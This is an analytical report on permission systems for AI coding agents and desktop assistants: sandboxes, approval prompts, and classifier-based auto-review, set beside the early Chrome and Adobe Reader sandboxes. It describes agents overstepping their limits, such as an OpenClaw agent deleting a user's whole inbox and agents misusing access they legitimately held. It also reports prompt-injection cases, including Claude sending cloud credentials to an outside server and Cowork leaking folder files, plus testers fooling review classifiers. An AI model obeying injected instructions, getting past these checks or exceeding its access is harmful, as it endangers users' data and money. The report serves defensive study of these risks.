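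| Option that removes the limits | `bypassPermissions` mode | `--yolo` | YOLO mode | Run Everything |

Here, a classifier is an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Cursor first tries to run a command in its sandbox and uses the classifier for commands that need more access. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, so by default the classifier is the main check on its commands.

The defaults restrict reading less than writing. Cursor's agent can read files anywhere on the computer unless the user chooses a stricter setting, added in October 2026. Claude Code asks the first time its file tools read something outside the project, but the user can respond by allowing all such reads from then on. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains how users can make particular files unreadable to Codex, but they have to set this up themselves.

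The developer adding the date library would have a different experience with each agent. Gemini CLI would show a prompt for each command. Codex could run many tests in its sandbox but would need approval to install the library, because the installation uses the network and may write to a cache outside the project. Cursor could probably install the library in its sandbox, since its default list of nearly 100 allowed internet addresses includes the main package registries. Claude Code's classifier lets the agent install packages the project already lists, but it would have to check the new one against the developer's request.

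A list of permitted addresses makes installation easier but can allow more than the user expects. Anthropic discovered this when outsiders reported a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The company had thought of its list as a set of safe destinations, but concluded that permitting an address permits everything the service there can do.

Makers of coding agents are also moving away from asking users to approve every action. In May 2026 Cursor stopped offering new users its Ask Every Time mode, though they can get the same effect by leaving the list of approved commands empty. Codex retired a policy that required approval for any command it did not recognize as safe, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). Claude Code still has a mode that asks about most actions but no longer starts in it. Of the four, only Gemini CLI still asks about each change and command by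 default.

The names of the options that remove the limits serve partly as warnings. YOLO stands for "you only live once", which Google's documentation changes to "you only look once". The Codex option is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, and Claude Code has a similar one, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic recommends using it only in a container or virtual machine, where the agent cannot damage the rest of the computer. Even with this option on, Claude Code normally requires approval before deleting the user's home folder. A recent version has a setting, with "even more dangerously" in its name, that removes that prompt too.

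According to Docker's *YOLO Mode*, developers want options that remove approval prompts because a careful agent can produce dozens of prompts while building a single feature. Docker sells containers for running software in isolation, so it has an interest in developers running agents in them.

### Claude Code's prompts and optional sandbox

When Claude Code came out, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run most commands or use the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers who could understand the commands, but approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

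In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code. On the Mac it uses Seatbelt, the built-in sandboxing system, and on Linux it uses Bubblewrap, which Flatpak also uses to sandbox programs. A command in the sandbox can read files and change those in the project, but it has no network access by default. The same limits apply to any programs the command starts. Because the operating system enforces these limits, Claude Code can run commands in the sandbox without asking the user to approve each one.

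Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented, and it applies only to people who turn the sandbox on with a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox covers shell commands but not everything else in a session, and on Windows it works only through Windows Subsystem for Linux.

Anthropic's engineers described sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Two Cursor users described similar problems, though two complaints can't show how common they are. In the forum thread *Running in Sandbox vs Allowlist* (2025), one reported that simple commands failed in the sandbox. The other, in *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, wanted to avoid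 the sandbox "because so many things fail there", but considered it unsafe to run everything without approval. He asked for a list of approved commands without a sandbox, which Cursor's settings no longer seemed to offer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that restrictions on Codex frustrate users and often make long unattended sessions impossible. In one example, an agent has to stop and wait for permission to fetch Google's home page. Some users respond by switching to full access, and others write rules that approve too much or accept commands they do not fully understand.

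### How many users remove the limits

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 it reported 97%, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company regards this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users don't read the prompts, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, even though it checks each one. Anthropic's comparison with another kind of prompt is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may be objecting to the design of the software rather than to a danger, but they are evidently willing to say no when they care about the question.

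Anthropic also published figures on how often people remove the prompts:

- A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions.
- 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

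The first figure counts sessions, so it does not mean that a quarter of users work this way. Some of those sessions may run in containers, as Anthropic recommends. The second figure counts people who removed almost every check together with people who got tired of approving a single command, so the share who have used the bypass mode could be much smaller.

Most of the rules allow any command that begins with the name of an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program the agent writes. Anthropic considers such rules roughly equivalent to approving everything. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved all commands beginning with "python". One user had permanently approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no limits.

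In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of judging each step. Anthropic doubts this will keep working as commands become more complicated and people run several agents at once.

### Auto mode

Anthropic's answer was to have a classifier make most of the decisions. The company announced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an early version for customers on its Team plan, who had to turn it on (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*). When the agent wants to do something in this mode, Claude Code generally proceeds as follows:

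1. It applies the user's own rules, which may allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt. It ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without review, apart from protected settings files and the first read outside the project.
3. It sends most other actions to the classifier, which compares them with what the user asked for and a list of dangerous kinds of action.
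4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's explanations nor an attacker's text could sway the classifier toward approval. A separate check scans what the agent reads for prompt injection and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious.

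Before the launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real examples of overeager behavior, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to tidy up a set of changes does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

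Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions altogether, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully checked every action.

Anthropic has since loosened some of the classifier's rules and tightened others. At launch, the rules blocked the agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, the version that everyone else builds on. By November, the default rules generally allowed this for the project the user had opened. Anthropic has also added restrictions, such as blocks on requesting certain cloud credentials and on weakening tests that check a program's security. Users can add their own rules.

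Auto mode was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. By late November it was the default on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, with exceptions such as organizations whose settings follow US health-privacy law. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three sets of proposed changes the next morning.

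OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026, but it works together with the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. The reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected 7. Codex found a safer approach in 4 of those 7 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

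### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To support the change of default, Anthropic compared its classifier with people answering permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

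The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often one caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The decline among people fits the earlier studies of repeated dialogs, although those studies did not examine decisions about dangerous access.

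The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command and may have cared more about finishing. Developers might pay closer attention when their own files are at risk. The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas in real work, whether an action is a mistake often depends on what the user meant. That may be why the classifier missed 11% here but 17% of the real overeager actions in the earlier test.

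Anthropic designed the comparison, sells the product that did better in it, and benefits when customers leave agents running longer. It said in the same announcement that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produced about 25% more sets of proposed changes. An independent repetition with developers' own code would be more convincing, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Even if people were four times as likely to catch the commands in their own projects, they would have caught only about 54% of them.

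Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had an AI model rate the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode, and some choose manual approval because their work is risky. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on live systems. Sessions like his could do more damage even if he reviewed every command well.

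In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on several models. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with permissions bypassed, so auto mode had little left to prevent. Against an OpenAI model in Codex, the attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time with full access. This suggests that Auto-review helped substantially, although OpenAI had released a new version of it by the time Anthropic published the results.

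### Fixed limits or a model's judgment

Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django web framework, objected to auto mode on the day it was announced. Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he was not convinced by protections against prompt injection that rely on AI, because they do not give the same result every time. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections by fixed rules, which he trusted far more than a model's judgment.

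Willison gave package installation as an example. Auto mode's default rules let the agent install the packages on a project's own list. If the list doesn't specify a package's exact version, the installer may fetch the newest one, which an attacker could have altered. He noted that this had happened that morning to LiteLLM, a popular Python package. The install command would match what the user wanted, so comparing the two would give a classifier no basis for blocking it.

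An agent in a sandbox that allows access to the package registry would also download the altered package. The main advantage of Willison's approach is that the sandbox would still prevent the package from reading files or contacting addresses outside the limits, even when neither a human nor a model has recognized the danger.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that it could not rely on its model-based defenses here, because they look for departures from the user's request and the instruction had come from the user. Only limits on the network and on access to the credentials would have prevented this. The company wrote more generally that protection by a model will never be completely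 effective and "can't stand alone".

But a sandbox cannot evaluate the purpose of an action it permits. If a developer lets an agent use a shared code server, the sandbox cannot distinguish the changes the developer requested from the deletion of a colleague's branch. In several incidents in Anthropic's log, agents misused access they legitimately had. A classifier can catch some of these cases. It also needs less configuration than a sandbox, which matters because people may turn off a sandbox they find too troublesome.

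Willison's objection therefore applies most strongly to Claude Code's default, where the sandbox is optional. Codex and Cursor use a sandbox first and a classifier for what falls outside it, although both let an approved command run without the sandbox. The makers do not claim that the classifier is always right. Trębacz and colleagues reported that their testers had misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and did not expect such systems ever to provide fixed guarantees. In July, Cursor's *Run Modes* included the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary". The heading was gone by November, but Cursor still warned that the classifier could make mistakes.

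OpenAI restricts Codex more tightly for its own employees than for its customers. Its published configuration for internal use requires the sandbox and does not offer full access. It lets Codex reach expected internet addresses, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A company with staff to maintain these address rules can spare each developer much of the work that sandboxing would otherwise create.

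### Agents that run in the cloud

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can all run the agent on their makers' servers, which can avoid some of this conflict. The developer's home folder isn't there, so the agent can use the machine freely without putting the developer's other files at risk. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval. Willison described the web version of Claude Code as in effect a sandboxed copy of the mode that skips permissions, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025).

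Codex's cloud version handles the package example in two stages. During setup, it can use the network and any credentials the developer has supplied to install the listed packages. It then removes the credentials and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts work. The tests can use everything installed during setup, but while they run, an altered package can't steal the setup credentials or, unless the developer has enabled internet access, send the project's code anywhere.

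This works well when the developer knows in advance what the project needs. If the agent turns out to need the date library halfway through, the developer has to either allow internet access or change the setup and start again. Claude Code's web version keeps a different credential, the developer's GitHub login, outside the agent's machine. A separate service checks each request, including which branch the agent is trying to change, and adds the login only if the request is permitted.

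## AI assistants that operate a personal computer

A coding agent usually works in one project folder, which is an obvious boundary for a sandbox. An assistant that handles someone's mail, files and bills has no such folder. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that spread quickly in early 2026, runs with the user's full permissions unless the user restricts it. Anthropic's Cowork and an experimental Windows feature started with a confined space, and users choose what to share with it.

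### An invoice to find, file and pay

Suppose Anna asks an assistant to find an electricity invoice in her mail, save it in her Invoices folder and pay it. The table shows what each design needs from her. The Windows column describes the November 2025 test version.

| Step | OpenClaw | Cowork | Windows agent workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice | A mail login, or a browser already logged in to her mail | A connector, meaning a link to her mail service | Probably a new login, since the agent has its own account |
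| File it | Nothing more | The folder, connected through a desktop program that has to stay open | Nothing more, if the folder is in one of the shared locations |
| Pay it | A browser logged in to her bank | A bank login in Cowork's browser, or control of a program on her screen | Probably a new login |

An assistant that pays a user's invoices is unusually exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that an attack requires the assistant both to read something from outside the sources the user trusts and to be able to take actions that could harm the user. Paying invoices meets both conditions, because a stranger can send the user an invoice and the assistant is supposed to send money. A sandbox can keep the assistant away from the user's photographs and SSH keys, but it cannot distinguish a correct payment from one to the wrong account.

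### OpenClaw's default access

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat services such as Telegram. Its central process, the Gateway, holds the chat connections, settings and credentials, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. The assistant acts through skills, each of which combines a tool with instructions for using it.

In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation stated that by default the assistant runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval, and called this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The default is meant for a computer controlled by one trusted person. Users can add approval prompts or a sandbox, and the documentation recommends a sandbox to anyone who needs a strong boundary.

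OpenClaw's defaults are stricter about who can give it instructions. OpenClaw's *Security* says that on an ordinary installation only programs on the same computer can connect to the Gateway, and that most chat channels reply to a stranger with a pairing code instead of acting on the message. These limits do little to protect Anna's errand, because the invoice's text reaches the model through her own mail.

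Published descriptions of OpenClaw's default settings conflict. One user complained that OpenClaw shipped with the Gateway open to anyone who found its internet address. According to the documentation, this is true only of the version packaged for containers, which that user may have installed. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's tools as running in hardened containers, which contradicts the documented default. The paper's account of the optional controls is more convincing. OpenClaw lets users write lists of permitted actions for the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, with complicated rules about which list prevails. Users who misunderstand these rules may weaken their protection without noticing.

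### What went wrong

The AI agent OpenClaw shortens long conversations to fit within what its model can process at once. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a case in which this removed the safety instructions, and the agent deleted a user's entire inbox without asking for confirmation. If the mail service had given the agent read-only access, it could not have deleted the inbox, even without the safety instructions.

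The same paper warns that an agent using the user's browser may inherit logins to mail, a bank or a company network. The errand is convenient because Anna has already logged in to everything it needs, but a mistake about one invoice could affect any account she has open.

Skills added another risk. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish one on ClawHub, OpenClaw's sharing site. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* cites an evaluation in which about 26% of community tools contained security flaws. The security company Koi Security found others that were malicious from the start. Anna could install a skill for reading invoices and give its author's code free access to her computer, much as a photo editor without a sandbox gives free access to a plug-in.

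Approval prompts helped by varying amounts. Another evaluation cited in the paper found that OpenClaw's defenses succeeded in 17% of tests involving tools when no human approved the actions, and in 19% to 92% when someone did. This wide range suggests that adding a prompt guarantees little by itself.

*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, collected warnings from large companies. Microsoft advised people not to use OpenClaw with their main work or personal accounts, and to run it at least in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) with limited credentials. Trend Micro told company security chiefs to protect it as carefully as a production server. Trend Micro sells security products and gains from such concern, but the advice is reasonable for a program that can run any command. If Anna followed Microsoft's advice, the assistant couldn't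 start her errand, because the invoice is in her main mail account. She could forward invoices to a separate account for the assistant, which would keep the rest of her mail out of its reach.

### What OpenClaw and other companies changed

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register. A new credential store keeps credentials in a protected place but does not encrypt them on disk. Installation became simpler because it postpones complicated settings. This makes the defaults more important, since a new user can give the agent work before deciding what it should be able to access.

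A Trail of Bits security audit of OpenClaw confirmed 24 flaws, two of them serious and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). OpenClaw fixed all the flaws it could act on. Some arose because permissions did not carry through every step of a task, and the auditors warned that a long-running agent must lose access as soon as the user withdraws it. The repairs make OpenClaw's restrictions more reliable for people who use them but do not narrow the default access, which OpenClaw regards as a design choice.

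In October, a hobbyist also found that OpenClaw version 2026.9.3 could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder when the sandbox was off (ClawBeat, *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries*, 2026). This was one test on one Mac, using a small model.

Other companies built sandboxes around OpenClaw. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* describes NemoClaw, which runs the assistant in a sandbox with fixed rules for file and network access. NemoClaw prompts the operator when the assistant tries to reach an unlisted address. The default list of allowed addresses includes Telegram and ClawHub, so the agent can still send messages out and download skills from strangers, although the sandbox limits what those skills can reach. OpenAI runs persistent agents of this kind with Codex's sandbox and automatic reviewer, and gives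 each agent a separate identity.

### Cowork and its virtual machine

Anthropic introduced Cowork in January 2026 for office work. Its first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. It could access only two folders on the disk, the one the user had picked and Claude's settings folder, and passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. Anthropic reasoned that office workers could not be expected to judge typed commands, so the boundary should not depend on their approval. No component outside the virtual machine could make exceptions.

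Cowork did not work at all if its virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic soon moved the part that handles the conversation and chooses actions out of the virtual machine and onto the computer itself. The company considered the effect on security minimal because code written by the agent still ran inside the virtual machine. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* shows that the part outside also reads and writes files in connected folders, limited by permission checks in Anthropic's own program. For those operations, the user relies on the checks being correct rather than on the virtual machine.

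Local tool servers, add-ons that connect Cowork to programs on the computer, also moved outside the sandbox because some had to work with a database or another program on the computer and could not do so from inside. They run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so installing one can undo much of the confinement.

The remaining boundary has had faults. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that researchers had shown Cowork reaching Mac files beyond it, and that Anthropic had partially mitigated the problem. In the earlier case of the permitted internet address, a malicious file in a shared folder caused Cowork to send other files from that folder to an attacker's account on Anthropic's service, even though the virtual machine worked as designed. Anthropic fixed the leak by accepting only requests that carry the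 session's credentials. For Anna, such a leak would have exposed whatever else she kept with her invoices, but not the rest of her disk.

### Cowork's move to the cloud

Users had a different complaint about the virtual machine. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026) in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, said people "didn't love the disk, battery, and performance cost" and disliked that work stopped when they closed the laptop. davidellett reported in *Claude Desktop spawns 1.8 GB Hyper-V VM on every launch* that the machine started even when he only wanted to chat.

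In July Anthropic began running Cowork on its own servers by default, while still supporting local sessions, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*. On 6 October it removed the local option for new tasks on individual plans (Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*). Each session now gets a temporary sandbox in the cloud. When a task needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop program fetches a copy, but only if the file is in a connected folder. Credentials for connectors never enter the sandbox.

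Code the agent writes therefore no longer runs on the user's computer, which separates the two more strongly than before, but the files it works on now go to Anthropic's servers. The model always ran in the cloud, so anything it read already had to go there. Under the old design, however, code could process a file locally without the model reading all of it.

Anthropic directs people to Claude Code if they want new tasks to stay on their own computer. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, so when someone leaves the cloud to protect private files, the assistant may be less confined on the computer that stores them. Businesses with existing desktop installations could still run Cowork locally in October.

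Anthropic has also made Cowork less distinct by merging it with its ordinary chat, so users no longer choose a separate place for tasks. The merger came in September for individual plans, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced it for large organizations on 23 October. According to Vonk's *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (2026), manual approval is the default in the merged product, although users can choose automatic approval for a conversation. Claude Code defaults to automatic approval.

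### Where Cowork's confinement ends

Cowork can find and file Anna's invoice within its boundary, but Anthropic advises users to avoid sharing folders that hold financial documents. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* gives the university's staff and students similar guidance. Anna could follow the spirit of this advice by sharing a folder that holds only new invoices and moving them to her main records herself.

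Payment is harder to confine. In August Anthropic gave Cowork its own browser, without the user's existing tabs and logins (Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*), so Anna would have to log in to her bank there on purpose. Cowork can also operate programs by clicking and typing on her screen, but Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is no sandbox between Claude and those programs. Cowork asks before using each one and blocks investment and cryptocurrency programs by default. Anthropic strongly advises against using either method to manage financial accounts, and holds the user responsible for any purchase.

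Anthropic opened screen control to business plans as a test on 20 November 2026, leaving it off until an organization's owner enables it, according to *Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Business Plans* (Faisal, 2026). The feature lets Cowork use programs that have no connector, but it does so outside the sandbox.

Some early readers thought Anthropic was still asking too much of users. In *Cowork*, a Hacker News discussion of the launch, a commenter objected to telling people without technical training to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Rieseberg replied that the work ran in a full virtual machine with access only to the folders the user had chosen. This addressed the risk to the rest of the computer but not to those folders.

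Company administrators also objected to the confinement, because it made the agent harder to supervise. Their security software monitors what programs do on each computer, but the virtual machine hid the agent's activity from it. The cloud version hides it too. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of what Cowork has done, but admits that reading them afterwards is no substitute for live monitoring. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) noted in September that Cowork's activity was still missing from the audit log, though a separate compliance service covered it. With OpenClaw, security teams had worried instead that the agent could reach too much.

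### A separate Windows account for the agent

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Copilot Actions, the company's assistant for operating programs, runs under its own user account with a separate desktop, called the agent workspace. The assistant has a limited view of what the user is doing, and the user can watch it or take over.

This separates the agent from the user with the old barrier between people who share a computer. A file's access list can then include Anna but not the agent. Under AppContainer, by contrast, a confined program still runs as Anna, with some of her rights removed. *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11* copies Microsoft's description of the workspace as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. The workspace could therefore avoid some of the battery drain and disk use that Cowork's users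 disliked.

An agent that runs in a separate account still needs access to the user's files. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reported that turning on the feature gave agents access to commonly used folders such as Desktop, Pictures and Videos. If a user keeps invoices on the desktop, the separate account does not protect them or anything else in that folder. It mainly protects files stored elsewhere and the user's logins, because a new account would not normally share the open sessions in the user's browser.

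The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer. Testers began receiving it in November 2025, and support for connectors followed in December. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) still described it as experimental in June 2026.

Users objected to Microsoft's new agent feature for Windows before most of them could try it. Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, limited replies to a post about the company's plans for agents after heavy criticism, and Windows Latest discussed the feature in the context of a wider backlash against Copilot. People were objecting to AI in Windows in general, so their criticism is weak evidence of whether they would accept the boundary Microsoft had set.

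### Whether people chose OpenClaw for its access

OpenClaw's popularity could suggest that people prefer an assistant without a sandbox. This is plausible because broad access lets the assistant run errands with the logins and folders a user already has. OpenClaw's developers also say they deliberately left out permission prompts to shape how the product feels to use.

The evidence from users is mixed. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of what users wrote about OpenClaw, found that they decided what the agent could access at installation, rather than during each task. Some kept it away from their own data. One put OpenClaw on a rented Amazon server "to avoid it having access to my files", and another was afraid to connect it to company data. These people wanted the assistant but added a boundary that it did not have by default. The study does not show how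 common such users were, and how people handled access is only indirect evidence of why they chose the product.

OpenClaw is free and open source, although users may have to pay for the model, while Cowork requires a paid subscription. In July, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* listed Team plans at $20 per person per month. OpenClaw users can choose their model, and one person in the study planned to use a model on his own hardware for internal work. *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents, attributes part of OpenClaw's popularity to the easy sharing of skills on ClawHub. Novelty probably helped too, since few people had previously been able to send a chat message and have an assistant act on their computer.

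Users may have cared as much about when an assistant was available as about what it could access. OpenClaw could take requests by chat on a computer that stayed on, while Cowork at first stopped when the laptop closed. The complaints Rieseberg reported were about this and the burden of running a virtual machine, not the limit on folders. Anthropic responded by moving the sandbox to the cloud, which suggests that the inconvenience came largely from running it on the user's computer. However, Rieseberg was defending a product decision, and people who found the folder limit intolerable may have left without complaining.

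OpenClaw's popularity in early 2026 also does not show that it has more users than Cowork. Subscriber numbers would not settle the question, because many subscribers may never use Cowork. Comparing OpenClaw 2.0 with its sandbox on and off would be a better test, since the price, skills and choice of model stay the same. If many people turned the sandbox on and later turned it off, that would be much stronger evidence that they disliked the confinement itself.

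## What separated accepted confinement from resisted confinement, and whether agents face the same pressures

In 2008, Google sandboxed the parts of Chrome that handle web pages, and in 2010 Adobe did the same for PDF handling in Reader. Both sandboxes caused some trouble, but most people kept opening pages and PDFs as before. Google and Adobe confined their own programs, whereas Apple and Microsoft set rules for other developers' programs. The makers of AI agents also build their own sandboxes, but their agents run many tools from other developers.

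### Chrome's page processes

In 2008 most browsers ran with all the user's permissions, so a malicious page that exploited a bug could read or change any of the user's files. Google reasoned in Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) that perfect code is almost impossible in a project as large as a browser, which spends most of its time handling untrusted material.

In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis describe how Google split the browser into two parts. A rendering engine interprets pages, decodes pictures and runs scripts inside a sandbox, usually with a separate copy for each tab. A trusted browser kernel runs outside the sandbox, where it keeps the saved passwords, connects to the network and displays the windows. It acts as a broker, checking requests from inside the sandbox and carrying out the permitted ones.

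Suppose Anna attaches letter.txt to a message in her web mail. The browser kernel shows her a file picker and records which file she picks. The copy of the rendering engine running her mail page may then upload letter.txt until that copy closes, but an attacker who has taken it over cannot upload anything else from her disk.

Chrome did not require website owners to change anything. Barth and colleagues made this a requirement because a browser is only as useful as the sites it can display. An earlier research browser, Tahoma, isolated sites more strongly, but site owners had to publish a list of addresses to benefit, and users had to approve each site. Chrome passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and its developers visited the 500 most popular sites and fixed the problems they found.

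In return they accepted weaker protection. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could still steal the cookies for every website, so the sandbox protected Anna's files but not her online accounts. To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues examined flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the previous year. Of the 54 that let an attacker run code, Chrome's design would have confined the attack in 38, or 70.4%. Chrome's own developers made this estimate, but they based it on real bugs.

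At first Google also left plug-ins such as Flash outside the sandbox with full user authority, because confining them would have broken existing sites. In 2013 it announced that it would phase out plug-ins built on the old NPAPI interface, which Chrome's built-in Flash no longer used. According to Google's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013), only six of these plug-ins were each still used by more than 5% of Chrome users. Google planned to block NPAPI plug-ins by default from January 2014, with temporary exceptions for the most popular, and later to remove support. It therefore imposed its strictest rule, ending support for these plug-ins, only after most people had stopped needing them.

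Microsoft had the same difficulty with Internet Explorer. According to Microsoft (2017), versions 10 and 11 offered a stronger sandbox based on AppContainer, but it stayed optional because older add-ons could not run in it. Its successor, Edge, did not support those add-ons and always ran in AppContainer. Microsoft later tightened Edge's sandbox by removing the access that all sandboxed programs normally share and restoring only what the browser needed. It said UWP did not work the same way because this took "a lot of work". The effort was worthwhile for a browser because attackers target browsers often.

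Some conflicts with other companies' software remain. Chromium's *Third Party Developers* tells developers to stop putting their code into Chrome's processes, but makes exceptions for accessibility software and lets companies allow the practice on their own computers. Microsoft also lets administrators take Edge's page processes out of AppContainer if outside software must run inside them. Chrome has a similar switch, but Tenable's security checklist item *2.30 Ensure 'Enable Renderer App Container' Is Enabled* warns that using it weakens the sandbox.

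### Adobe Reader's Protected Mode

Adobe had a pressing reason to confine Reader, because attackers often used malicious PDFs to break into Windows computers. In Dark Reading's *What Adobe's New PDF Sandbox Really Means For Attackers*, security researcher Dino Dai Zovi expected a sandbox to protect people sooner than fixing every flaw would.

Reader X introduced Protected Mode, a sandbox that was on by default, in November 2010. Reader processes each PDF inside the sandbox and sends other requests to a broker. The first version limited what Reader could write but not what it could read, according to eWeek's *Adobe Reader X Sandboxing Security Technology Arrives*. An attacker would have had trouble installing malware but could still have read the user's documents.

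Later versions restricted reading too. Adobe's *Sandbox Protections* explains that Reader can read a PDF the user opens in a dialog or by double-clicking, but has to ask before following a link to another PDF on the disk. Searching a folder of PDFs requires broader access. If the user agrees to the search, Reader can read all the user's files until it restarts. Adobe considers this better than having people turn off Protected Mode.

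Adobe did most of the work on Reader's protected mode, with help from Microsoft's Office security team and the Chrome team, according to Dark Reading's *Upcoming security feature for Adobe Reader puts PDFs in protected mode*. Microsoft competed with Adobe but had its own reason to help, because when attackers targeted Reader on Windows, "our customers suffer", as Microsoft's *Adobe Reader X* put it.

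Adobe Reader's sandbox, Protected Mode, also caused problems for other software companies. Adobe's *Protected Mode troubleshooting* lists antivirus products that can make Reader crash and six plug-ins that do not work properly in the sandbox. Some plug-in makers ask customers to turn Protected Mode off, and Thomson Reuters' *Error*, a help page for a document-management product, gives the same advice for fixing an error message. In the forum thread *Reader DC Protected Mode incompatibility* (2017), a user reported that Reader had offered to open without Protected Mode because of a conflict on his computer. The thread has had more than 67,000 views, which suggests that the problem was common, but the count does not show how many people accepted the offer.

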